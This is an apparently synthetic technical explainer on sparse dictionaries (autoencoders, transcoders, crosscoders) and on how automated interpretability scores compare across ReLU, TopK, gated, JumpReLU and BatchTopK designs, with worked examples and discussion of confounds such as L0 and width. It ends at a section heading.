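# Interpretability scores across sparse autoencoder, transcoder and crosscoder variants

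## Sparse dictionaries and how their latents are scored

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, and its designers hope each direction will represent one thing a person can name. Sparse dictionaries include sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders, which differ in what they take as input and what they reproduce. Researchers often compare them using an automated interpretability score. A language model writes a short description of each unit of the dictionary, then the same model or another one uses the description to predict where the unit is active in other text, and more accurate predictions give a higher score.

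### From activations to latents

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers mostly study these vectors in two places, the residual stream and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The residual stream is the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. The MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately, using a row of simple units called neurons.

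Interpreting neurons one at a time works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated inputs, in a small one-layer model. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features of the text than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so the extra directions must overlap and interfere (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). Superposition therefore helps only if few features are active at once.

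Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated features, even without superposition.

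A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions themselves. It takes an activation vector x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias b_enc and applies an activation function σ. In the original design, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f has one entry for each latent, and nearly all entries are zero on any token. The decoder turns f back into an activation vector x̂, which is the sum of the columns of W_dec, weighted by the entries of f, plus a bias. Each column is the direction of one latent. Each latent therefore has an encoder rule for when it fires and a decoder direction that it writes. The number of latents is the width of the dictionary. For an MLP layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072.

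Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity term is the sum of the absolute values of f's entries (its L1 norm), weighted by a constant λ. A larger λ yields fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, they found a smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to suggest one correct setting. They also fixed the length of every direction, since otherwise the network could reduce the sparsity term without making f sparser, by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

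Researchers want to control L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Gradient training cannot optimize L0 directly because a count does not change smoothly, so they penalize the L1 norm instead. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this penalty also shrinks every active value toward zero, including those that should be large.

A low L0 is of little use if the dictionary discards information the language model uses. To check this, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure the loss increase, which is how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a large loss increase of ln(40/25), or about 0.47 per token.

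Many papers report the same measurement as a share of loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with a suite of over 200 autoencoders, define it as

(H_dict − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

where H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H_dict the loss with the dictionary's output in place, and H_zero the loss after someone sets the activations to zero. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79%, so substituting it did 21% of the damage that deleting the layer's activations would do. The percentage depends on how much that deletion hurts. Two dictionaries at different places in a model can share a percentage and have quite different loss increases.

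### What the variants change

Each variant changes part of this scheme. TopK autoencoders replace ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold, below which its output is zero. Gated autoencoders split the encoder into one part that determines whether a latent fires and another that determines how strongly. Some researchers use an encoder with more than one layer of computation before f.

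Other variants keep the encoder and change the loss. Matryoshka autoencoders train each of several nested portions of the dictionary, from small to large, to reconstruct x. End-to-end training uses a loss that measures the dictionary's effect on the language model's later computation and output, while the standard loss measures only the distance between x and x̂.

The remaining variants change what the dictionary reads and reproduces. A transcoder reads the input of a model component, usually an MLP, and learns to reproduce that component's output. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output. A crosscoder's latents read from and write to several layers, or several models, at once.

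### From activating passages to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automated score for neurons. GPT-4 described what each neuron of GPT-2 responds to and then tested its own descriptions. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Researchers who trained sparse dictionaries then applied the procedure to latents. Many later comparisons, including SAEBench, follow the version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

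Paulo and colleagues ran their language models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fired. They marked the firing tokens, listed the strengths after each passage, and asked an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.

A scorer then uses the description to make predictions about passages, without seeing the latent's real activity in them. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages in which the latent fired, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 in which it did not. Fresh passages matter because a description can happen to fit the examples it was based on.

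Finally, the dictionary's score is the average score of a sample of its latents. Sample sizes vary considerably. SAEBench scores 1,000 latents per autoencoder, while *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty, scored 128, with 15 passages for the explainer, 15 for the test, and GPT-5-mini as the judge.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three kinds of test are common. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and had GPT-3.5 simulate each latent on ten 64-token fragments, five chosen from those that activated the latent most strongly and five chosen at random.

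Detection drops the individual tokens. The scorer reads whole passages and answers, for each, whether the latent fires anywhere in it. Fuzzing brings the tokens back in a simpler form: each passage arrives with some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions and scores, computes the fuzzing score as

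½ (TP/P + TN/N)

where TP/P is the share of correctly marked passages that the scorer accepts and TN/N the share of wrongly marked ones that it rejects. This is balanced accuracy, and it serves for detection too. Some researchers report an AUC in its place, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Cost explains much of the move away from simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

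The three can differ widely. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in cooking recipes. Such latents are common; one dictionary from Bricken and colleagues had over a hundred that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Given forty recipe snippets, the explainer writes "instructions in cooking recipes".

In the detection test, the scorer accepts 94 of the 100 passages in which the latent fires, because they are plainly recipes. It wrongly accepts 2 of the 100 passages in which the latent does not fire. The detection score is (0.94 + 0.98)/2 = 0.96.

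For simulation, take one short passage and treat each word or comma as a token:

| | Melt | the | butter | , | then | stir | in | the | flour | slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The scorer has put its high numbers on the cooking words, as the description suggests, and the correlation is −0.18. Adding a ten-token passage about football, with zeros in both rows, raises the correlation to 0.05, which is still about as bad as guessing. If the explainer had written "the word 'the' in cooking recipes", the scorer might have predicted 8 for both occurrences of "the" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation over the same twenty tokens would be 0.99. Since the latent is the same in both cases, a low score can mean either that nobody could describe the latent or only that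 this explainer failed to.

A fuzzing score depends on where the wrong marks go. Neuronpedia's version places them on random tokens in passages where the latent is silent. If the scorer accepts 80 of 100 recipes with "the" correctly marked and rejects 98 of 100 passages about other things, the score is 0.89. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the software, described a different test that places the wrong marks inside activating passages. The scorer must now reject a recipe with "butter" marked, although nothing in the description rules out that mark. If it rejects only 20 of 100 such recipes, the score falls to 0.50.

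Paulo and colleagues give examples of real latents whose scores differ widely between tests. One latent, described in short as web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could tell marked links from marked non-links, but not which part of a link activated the latent. Another latent, which fired on linking verbs, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because its description fitted the tokens well but gave almost no information about their contexts. Over 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but this does not settle which score to prefer.

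### Chance levels and easy tests

A scorer that guesses at random gets 0 on simulation and 0.5 on detection or fuzzing, if the test uses balanced accuracy or an AUC. Paulo and colleagues gave latents random descriptions and got a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. The latents of an untrained TopK autoencoder scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. For a trained autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, the medians were 0.76 and 0.74. A typical trained latent therefore scores about 0.25 higher than a latent with a random description, and a difference of 0.02 between two dictionaries is about a twelfth of that gap.

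The score expected from guessing varies between tests, so scores from different papers cannot be compared until someone has checked it. SAEBench shows its scorer fourteen passages per latent, ten random ones and four in which the latent fires, and reports plain accuracy. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about ten times in fourteen, or 0.71, so a score of 0.75, which is respectable on a balanced test, is barely above the baseline here. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, uses an intruder test, in which the scorer must pick the one example out of five that does not belong. Guessing would score 0.20 on this test, and the study counts a latent as interpretable if it scores at least 0.5.

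Scores also depend on which passages are chosen from those where the latent is silent. EleutherAI's example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case where the latent fires, but low precision because it also covers many where the latent is silent. "Stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses the cases after "won't". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies the strict standard that a neuron should fire on all and only the texts its description picks out. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most evaluations instead check a description only against the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures only recall.

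Random silent passages often fail to expose an overly broad description. Most latents fire in under 0.1% of the text, as Paulo and colleagues observe, so a random passage will seldom contain "stop". The invented recipe latent got its 0.96 this way. If the silent passages were instead recipes without the word "the", the scorer would accept nearly all of them and the score would drop to about 0.5.

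### Which latents, which passages

The average also depends on which latents are included. A latent can be scored only if it fires in enough passages of the text sample. Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 of their 4,096 latents because they never fired or fired on less than one token in a million. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the latents in a Gemma autoencoder of width 131,000 fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in one of width 16,000. The wider autoencoder's share fell to 15% on text closer to its training data. A frequency cut-off would therefore remove a larger share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one, and how much larger would depend on the corpus.

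van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, counted the effect directly. Of 300 candidate latents from one autoencoder on Pythia-160M, 258 fired at least once in a sample of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and 215 in a sample of Wikipedia. On a larger model, a requirement of ten activating examples per latent cut the number of usable latents by 51%.

The choice of which latents to score can completely hide a difference in interpretability. The Boltz-1 study first compared its most and least stable latents, matched on how often they fired, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was interpretable.

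A latent's score also depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for "buffer" and related words. Given passages from across the latent's whole range of activation strengths, the explainer produced a broad description that scored 0.93 on detection. Given only the strongest passages, it produced a narrower description about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74. The reverse happened with a latent for food, where the strongest passages led to a description that scored 0.89 and the broad sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. On average, the broad sample produces higher scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of example passages can by itself change which latents score highest.

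An average over a sample of latents is uncertain even if each latent is measured perfectly. In Paulo and colleagues' results, the middle half of the latents had detection scores between 0.63 and 0.85, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. At that spread, the difference between two dictionaries' averages has a margin of error of about ±0.04 with 128 latents from each, and about ±0.014 with 1,000 from each.

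### Equal L0 and equal width

L0 divided by the dictionary width is the share of tokens on which the average latent fires. With 16,384 latents, that share is 0.24% at an L0 of 40 and nearly 1% at an L0 of 160. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, it falls to 0.06%. A latent that fires rarely is more likely to have one simple cause. It is also easier to test, because random passages where it is silent will almost never resemble those where it fires. Lowering L0 or widening the dictionary can therefore raise the score with no improvement in the design. In the suite trained by Karvonen and colleagues, automated interpretability scores generally rose with width in all designs, and a lower L0 often helped.

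Comparing sparse autoencoders at different L0 values can reverse their ranking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained L1 and TopK autoencoders on the same synthetic activations, whose true features are known, and measured the share of 22 well-represented features that each recovered. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all of them and L1 recovered 77%. TopK's recovery fell to 53% at an L0 of 6, 23% at 9 and 11% at 13. Comparing TopK at 6 with L1 at 4 would therefore make L1 look better, even though TopK recovered more when both had an L0 of about 4. Recovery of known features differs from a description score, but description scores also need to be compared at matched L0.

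Matching L0 is simple for TopK, where the designer sets it directly. With a sparsity penalty, the designer sets λ and can measure the resulting L0 only after training. Karvonen and colleagues targeted six L0 values from 20 to 640 but sometimes missed them with the penalty-trained designs. They advise training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing whole curves, which shows whether a design scores higher at the same L0 or is merely sparser. Training data need to match too, and they trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

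Comparisons of scores need to account for width as well as L0. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary with unlimited width and an L0 of 1 could store one latent for every activation vector, reconstructing everything perfectly while explaining nothing about how the model represents text. Loss increase should also be reported alongside the score, because one of two dictionaries with equal L0 and width may leave out the parts of the activations that are hardest to describe and get a higher average score on the rest.

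## ReLU, TopK, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

ReLU, TopK, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders all have a linear decoder. They differ in how the encoder turns each latent's pre-activation z, its entry in W_enc x + b_enc, into an activation, and in how training keeps most activations at zero. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind adapted the last three designs to language models to fix faults in the ReLU design. All three reconstruct activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0, but it is much less certain that their latents are easier to describe.

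### Shrinkage and false positives

The L1 penalty depends on how large an activation is, not just on whether it is there. Take an autoencoder with a single latent, whose direction has length 1, and an input for which the correct activation is a. The loss is

(a − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the case where a and λ are both 1, and the autoencoder outputs ½. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage. The penalty takes the same amount off every activation, so weak ones lose a larger share of their value, and any below λ/2 disappear.

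Shrinkage should have little direct effect on an interpretability score. Detection and fuzzing depend only on whether a latent fires, and the correlation used in simulation stays the same if all activations shrink by the same factor.

A related and more important fault of ReLU is that it passes every positive value, so a latent can fire weakly on unrelated text. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always below zero, when the feature is absent. Training can stop the false activations by lowering the latent's bias, but this also makes the correct activations too weak.

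### TopK

A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest pre-activations:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is a learned vector that the encoder subtracts from its input. The rule itself guarantees sparsity, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term ‖x − x̂‖², with no penalty that pushes the surviving activations toward zero.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper that brought TopK to language models, tests for shrinkage by freezing a trained autoencoder's decoder and choice of active latents, then searching for the activation strengths that give the best reconstruction. These strengths were higher on average than the ones the encoder had produced in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage cannot fully explain why ReLU autoencoders reconstruct less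 accurately.

TopK's main drawback is that it uses exactly k latents on every token, however simple or complicated the text is, which the OpenAI researchers thought was probably not optimal. TopK autoencoders are still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses them specifically to avoid shrinkage.

### Gated encoders and JumpReLU

A gated encoder computes two pre-activations for each latent, π_gate for whether it fires and π_mag for how strongly:

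f = 1[π_gate > 0] · ReLU(π_mag)

The first factor is 1 when π_gate is positive and 0 otherwise. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues made both parts use the same weights. If w is a latent's encoder direction and u = w·(x − b_dec), where b_dec is the decoder's bias, then

π_gate = u + b_gate

π_mag = eʳu + b_mag

so the two parts differ only in their biases and in a learned scale eʳ.

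Training needs an extra step, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere else and so provides no gradient. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate))‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths directly. The last term trains the gate to pick useful latents by reconstructing x from the positive gate values alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy stops the penalised values from distorting the real decoder.

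The resulting autoencoders showed essentially no shrinkage and, at many places in the models, needed about half the L0 of a ReLU autoencoder to recover the same share of loss. To see how much of the improvement came from fixing shrinkage, the same researchers took a trained ReLU autoencoder, froze its directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. That removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement. The rest apparently came from better encoder and decoder directions, which would more plausibly improve descriptions than removing shrinkage would, since the encoder direction largely determines where a latent fires.

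A JumpReLU encoder has a single pre-activation z and a learned threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H is the step function, equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so values above the threshold pass through unchanged.

A gated encoder with shared weights computes exactly the same function. Its gate opens when u > −b_gate. Multiplying both sides by eʳ, which is always positive, and adding b_mag gives

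π_mag > b_mag − eʳb_gate

The right-hand side is a fixed number θ for each latent, so the latent outputs π_mag when π_mag exceeds θ and zero otherwise, which is JumpReLU_θ(π_mag). If θ is negative, the latent is an ordinary ReLU. Any difference between the scores of gated and JumpReLU autoencoders must therefore come from how they are trained. Without an encoder bias, TopK is also a JumpReLU, but its threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents exceed it.

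JumpReLU autoencoders use a penalty on L0 itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

On any one token, a tiny change in θ almost never changes this loss, so again there is no gradient. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because each small move of the threshold affects the few tokens whose pre-activations lie next to it. For a latent with decoder direction d, the gradient of the average loss is

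(E[2θ d·(x − x̂) | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The expectation measures how much the reconstruction error grows for each activation that a higher threshold would remove, and λ is the penalty that removing it would save. Training therefore raises θ as long as borderline activations are worth less than λ, and lowers it when they are worth more. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate this gradient from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ, using a technique called a straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing slope of the step with a narrow bump.

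To see how the rules differ, suppose a dictionary has four latents. On the first token, the features for latents 1 and 2 are present, and their correct activations are 3.0 and 1.2. On the second token, only the feature for latent 1 is present, at 3.0. The other positive pre-activations are interference from overlapping directions.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5 | 3.0, 0.3, 0.4, −0.5 |
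| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 3.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0 |
| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU gets either the set of active latents or their strengths wrong. TopK is right on the first token, but on the second it keeps a false activation of 0.4 because it must keep a fixed number of latents. JumpReLU is right on both tokens, though it would also remove a correct activation of 0.8. A gated encoder with eʳ = 2, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −0.5 gives the same results as JumpReLU, since its threshold is 0 − 2 × (−0.5) = 1. For the second latent on the first token, u is 0.6, so the gate value is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is positive, so the gate opens and the output is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

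### The first comparisons with ReLU

In the gated paper's human study, raters looked at 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma 7B, half from gated and half from ReLU autoencoders, without knowing which design each came from. They described each latent if they could and marked it as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues scored these answers 2, 1 and 0, then compared pairs of latents that came from the same model, layer and site and had the same rater.

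Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher than ReLU latents on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave p = 0.06. The results were unclear for each model alone, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma. The researchers concluded that gated latents were at least comparable to ReLU latents. The data slightly favor gated latents but are compatible with no difference or with one of about an eighth of the scale.

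The study may also have missed the improvement a threshold should bring, because raters mainly judged whether a description fitted the examples that activated the latent most strongly. A ReLU latent whose strong activations fit the description would rate well even if it also fired weakly on unrelated text.

OpenAI's researchers used a test that includes weak activations. It uses Neuron to Graph (N2G), an automatic method that describes a latent with patterns of tokens instead of English. N2G takes a passage that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding to see which ones matter, and turns those that don't into wildcards. The researchers built each set of patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and used another 16 to measure recall.

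On GPT-2 small, with equal width and similar L0, N2G explanations had more than 1.5 times as much recall for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. Their precision was slightly lower, at just over 0.9 times the ReLU figure. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. It is some of the best evidence from 2024 that a threshold makes latents easier to describe, because neither width nor L0 can explain much of the difference. But N2G can express only simple token patterns, so the result provides little evidence about latents that respond to meaning or to a wider context.

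A simulation score could easily fail to reflect the same improvement. Suppose a latent fires on six of twenty tokens, with strength 8 on two that fit its description and 0.5 on four that do not. If the scorer predicts 8 for those two and 0 elsewhere, recall is only 2/6, or 0.33, but the correlation is above 0.99 because the weak activations contribute almost nothing to it. If a TopK or JumpReLU encoder removed the four weak activations, recall would rise to 1 and the simulation score would hardly change.

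The same paper also reports scores for English descriptions of 400 latents in each of a set of GPT-2 small autoencoders with different widths and values of k. The researchers found it hard to see any trend in the scores. The scores partly distinguished the autoencoders with very large k, in which many latents fire on a large share of tokens, but little else. Since the scores did not clearly reflect changes in width and sparsity, they were unlikely to reflect a change of activation rule.

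Some of ReLU's disadvantage might also be easy to remove. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that users could prune a ReLU autoencoder's weakest activations after training. OpenAI's researchers found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a small penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a large penalty. A comparison of description scores that used unpruned ReLU autoencoders would therefore include a disadvantage that pruning might remove.

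### Three designs on Gemma 2 9B

*Jumping Ahead* reports the largest of the 2024 comparisons. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, MLP output and attention output (attention moves information between tokens), after layers 9, 20 and 31. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU autoencoders consistently increased the loss less than gated ones did, and by an amount similar to or slightly smaller than TopK ones. The comparison did not include trained ReLU autoencoders.

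The automated study used 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. For each latent, Gemini Flash, a Google language model, received passages that activated the latent to different degrees, wrote a description and then scored that description by simulation.

The three designs had similar average scores. The researchers describe the improvement from gated to JumpReLU as "small but notable" and say that scores varied far more within each design than between designs. They show the averages only as lines on a plot. They also scored a JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights, whose latents do little more than project the residual stream onto random directions and set low values to zero. It did markedly worse than the trained autoencoders, but its average correlation was clearly above zero.

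The human study covered 81 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three sites, three layers and three sparsity levels (L0 as close as possible to 20, 75 and 150). Each of five raters judged one latent from every autoencoder, in random order and without knowing where it came from, for a total of 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, so weak false positives could affect their judgments. They answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether each latent mostly represented one thing. The answers were distributed similarly for all three designs.

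### How much the Gemma study can show

The automated study used about 51,000 latents from each design, so the choice of latents should matter very little. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two designs' averages has a margin of error of about ±0.003. Even a small difference is therefore probably real for these autoencoders and this test, though it may have little to do with the activation rule.

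The scores are probably too high for all three designs, because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description. It could not see the real values while predicting, but the description could still be tailored to those passages. For example, if a latent fires on "Tuesday", "copper" and "seven" in those passages for no reason anyone can find, a description that lists the three words would predict its activations there very well and fail on new passages. We can't tell whether the differences between designs are too large or too small, since that depends on which design has more latents of this kind.

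The passages also all came from text that activated the latent, so the scorer had to pick out the right tokens within them but never had to recognise a passage where the latent was inactive. An overly broad description could therefore avoid much of the penalty for its false positives. The N2G results suggest that an activation rule is most likely to affect false positives, which this test was not well suited to finding.

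This helps explain the random baseline. Even a random direction gives higher values for some tokens than for others, and an explainer shown those tokens can describe them. Reusing the passages would raise the score further, but reuse is unlikely to be the only cause, because the untrained autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues tested on fresh passages also scored slightly above chance. The baseline is useful as a rough zero point, since a correlation of, say, 0.3 is less impressive if random directions also score above zero. But the baseline comes only from the residual stream at layer 20, while the averages for the trained designs combine three layers and three sites. Trained autoencoders also had some of their worst scores at layer 20, so the gap between the baseline and the averages is only approximate.

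A more serious problem, which the researchers point out, is that the averages combine autoencoders with very different L0 values. Suppose the score falls by 0.02 each time L0 doubles, whatever the design. If one design's autoencoders have L0 values of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 and another's have 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, the first will average 0.02 higher with no advantage at any given L0. The sparsity levels in the study need not have differed this much, since even a small mismatch could produce a "small but notable" difference. Pooling also makes the spread within each design look wider, because it adds differences between layers, sites and sparsity levels to those between latents.

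The human study avoids this problem by choosing similar L0 values for each design, but it is small. Each autoencoder has only five ratings, so if half of its latents are interpretable, the margin of error on that share is about ±44 percentage points. Even when the ratings are pooled, giving 135 per design, the margin of error on the difference between two designs is about ±12 points. The study makes a very large difference unlikely, but a difference of five or even ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

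Both studies also chose latents at random, which hides one known difference between the designs. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders do, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. These high-frequency latents never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary, or about 79 latents out of 131,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average, so they would barely affect an average over latents. But if 79 latents each fire on at least a tenth of tokens, about eight or more of them would be active on a typical token, and someone reading the active latents on a piece of text would see them constantly.

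*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. It reprints the human ratings and simulation scores from *Jumping Ahead* and describes them as showing "little discernible difference" between the three designs, which is a fair summary given the weaknesses of the test. The paper is sometimes cited for the claim that the designs are equally interpretable, but it adds no new evidence.

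### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024) compared TopK, gated and standard ReLU autoencoders. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. According to Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, the comparison found that TopK and gated latents were similarly interpretable, and that TopK had more latents that activated very often, which were harder to interpret when L0 was high.

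Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* used a more careful method. It describes six autoencoder designs, including the standard one, each with about 260,000 latents and trained on a medium-sized language model. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored the latents in two tests. In both, it saw examples that activated a latent and made predictions directly from them, without a written description, so a bad description could not lower a latent's score.

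In the sort test, Claude saw the strongest examples for two latents and had to decide which of them a new passage would activate. In the contrastive test, a language model first wrote pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible except that only one involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or the number 7. The researchers then looked for latents that fired on only one sentence of a pair, and Claude had to identify that sentence. Guessing gives 50% on either test. The contrastive test is harder to pass with a broad description, because the two sentences are so similar. Anthropic gives the example of a supposed "flower" latent that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

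All the newer designs did better than the standard one. They performed about equally well, and Anthropic warned against giving much weight to the small differences between them, which its tests probably could not measure reliably. It suggested choosing between them for other reasons, such as ease of use or how well they scale.

Anthropic found the advantage over ReLU by comparing the designs at equal reconstruction error, not at equal L0. The newer designs need fewer active latents to reach a given error. Gated autoencoders often needed about half as many, at least when Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured accuracy by loss recovered. Because a lower L0 can itself raise an interpretability score, the August result shows that the newer designs offer a better combination of accuracy and interpretability, but not that a TopK or gated latent would score higher than a ReLU latent at the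 same L0.

The choice of tests may also have favoured this outcome. Anthropic varied a standard autoencoder's width and amount of training data, and from several candidate measures kept those that improved when the training loss improved. The researchers were already confident that a lower loss meant better latents. This is a reasonable way to discard noisy measures, but it makes designs that better balance reconstruction and sparsity more likely to look more interpretable too.

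Most of the 2024 comparisons either left out ReLU or did not compare description scores at equal L0. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues trained all four designs, along with Matryoshka autoencoders, at three widths and a range of L0 values.

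## Matryoshka autoencoders and the SAEBench comparison

SAEBench compares seven autoencoder designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder but gradually changes the L1 penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. Most of the seven designs were attempts to reconstruct activations better at a given L0. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct slightly worse, but they are meant to stop general latents from developing gaps.

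### BatchTopK

A TopK autoencoder uses exactly k latents on every token. BatchTopK instead keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B tokens and sets the rest to zero. The target is still an average of k latents per token, but a complicated token can use more than a simple one.

In the earlier two-token example, the positive pre-activations were 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 on the first token and 3.0, 0.3 and 0.4 on the second. TopK with k = 2 kept a false 0.4 on the second token. BatchTopK with K = 1.5 keeps the three largest of the six values (3.0, 3.0 and 1.2), which are the three correct ones. This result depends on choosing K well, since BatchTopK would also keep a 0.4 with K = 2.

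During training, BatchTopK chooses a token's active latents based partly on the other tokens in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, researchers replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, which they set on training data to give the same average L0. The finished autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all latents.

### How specific latents absorb general ones

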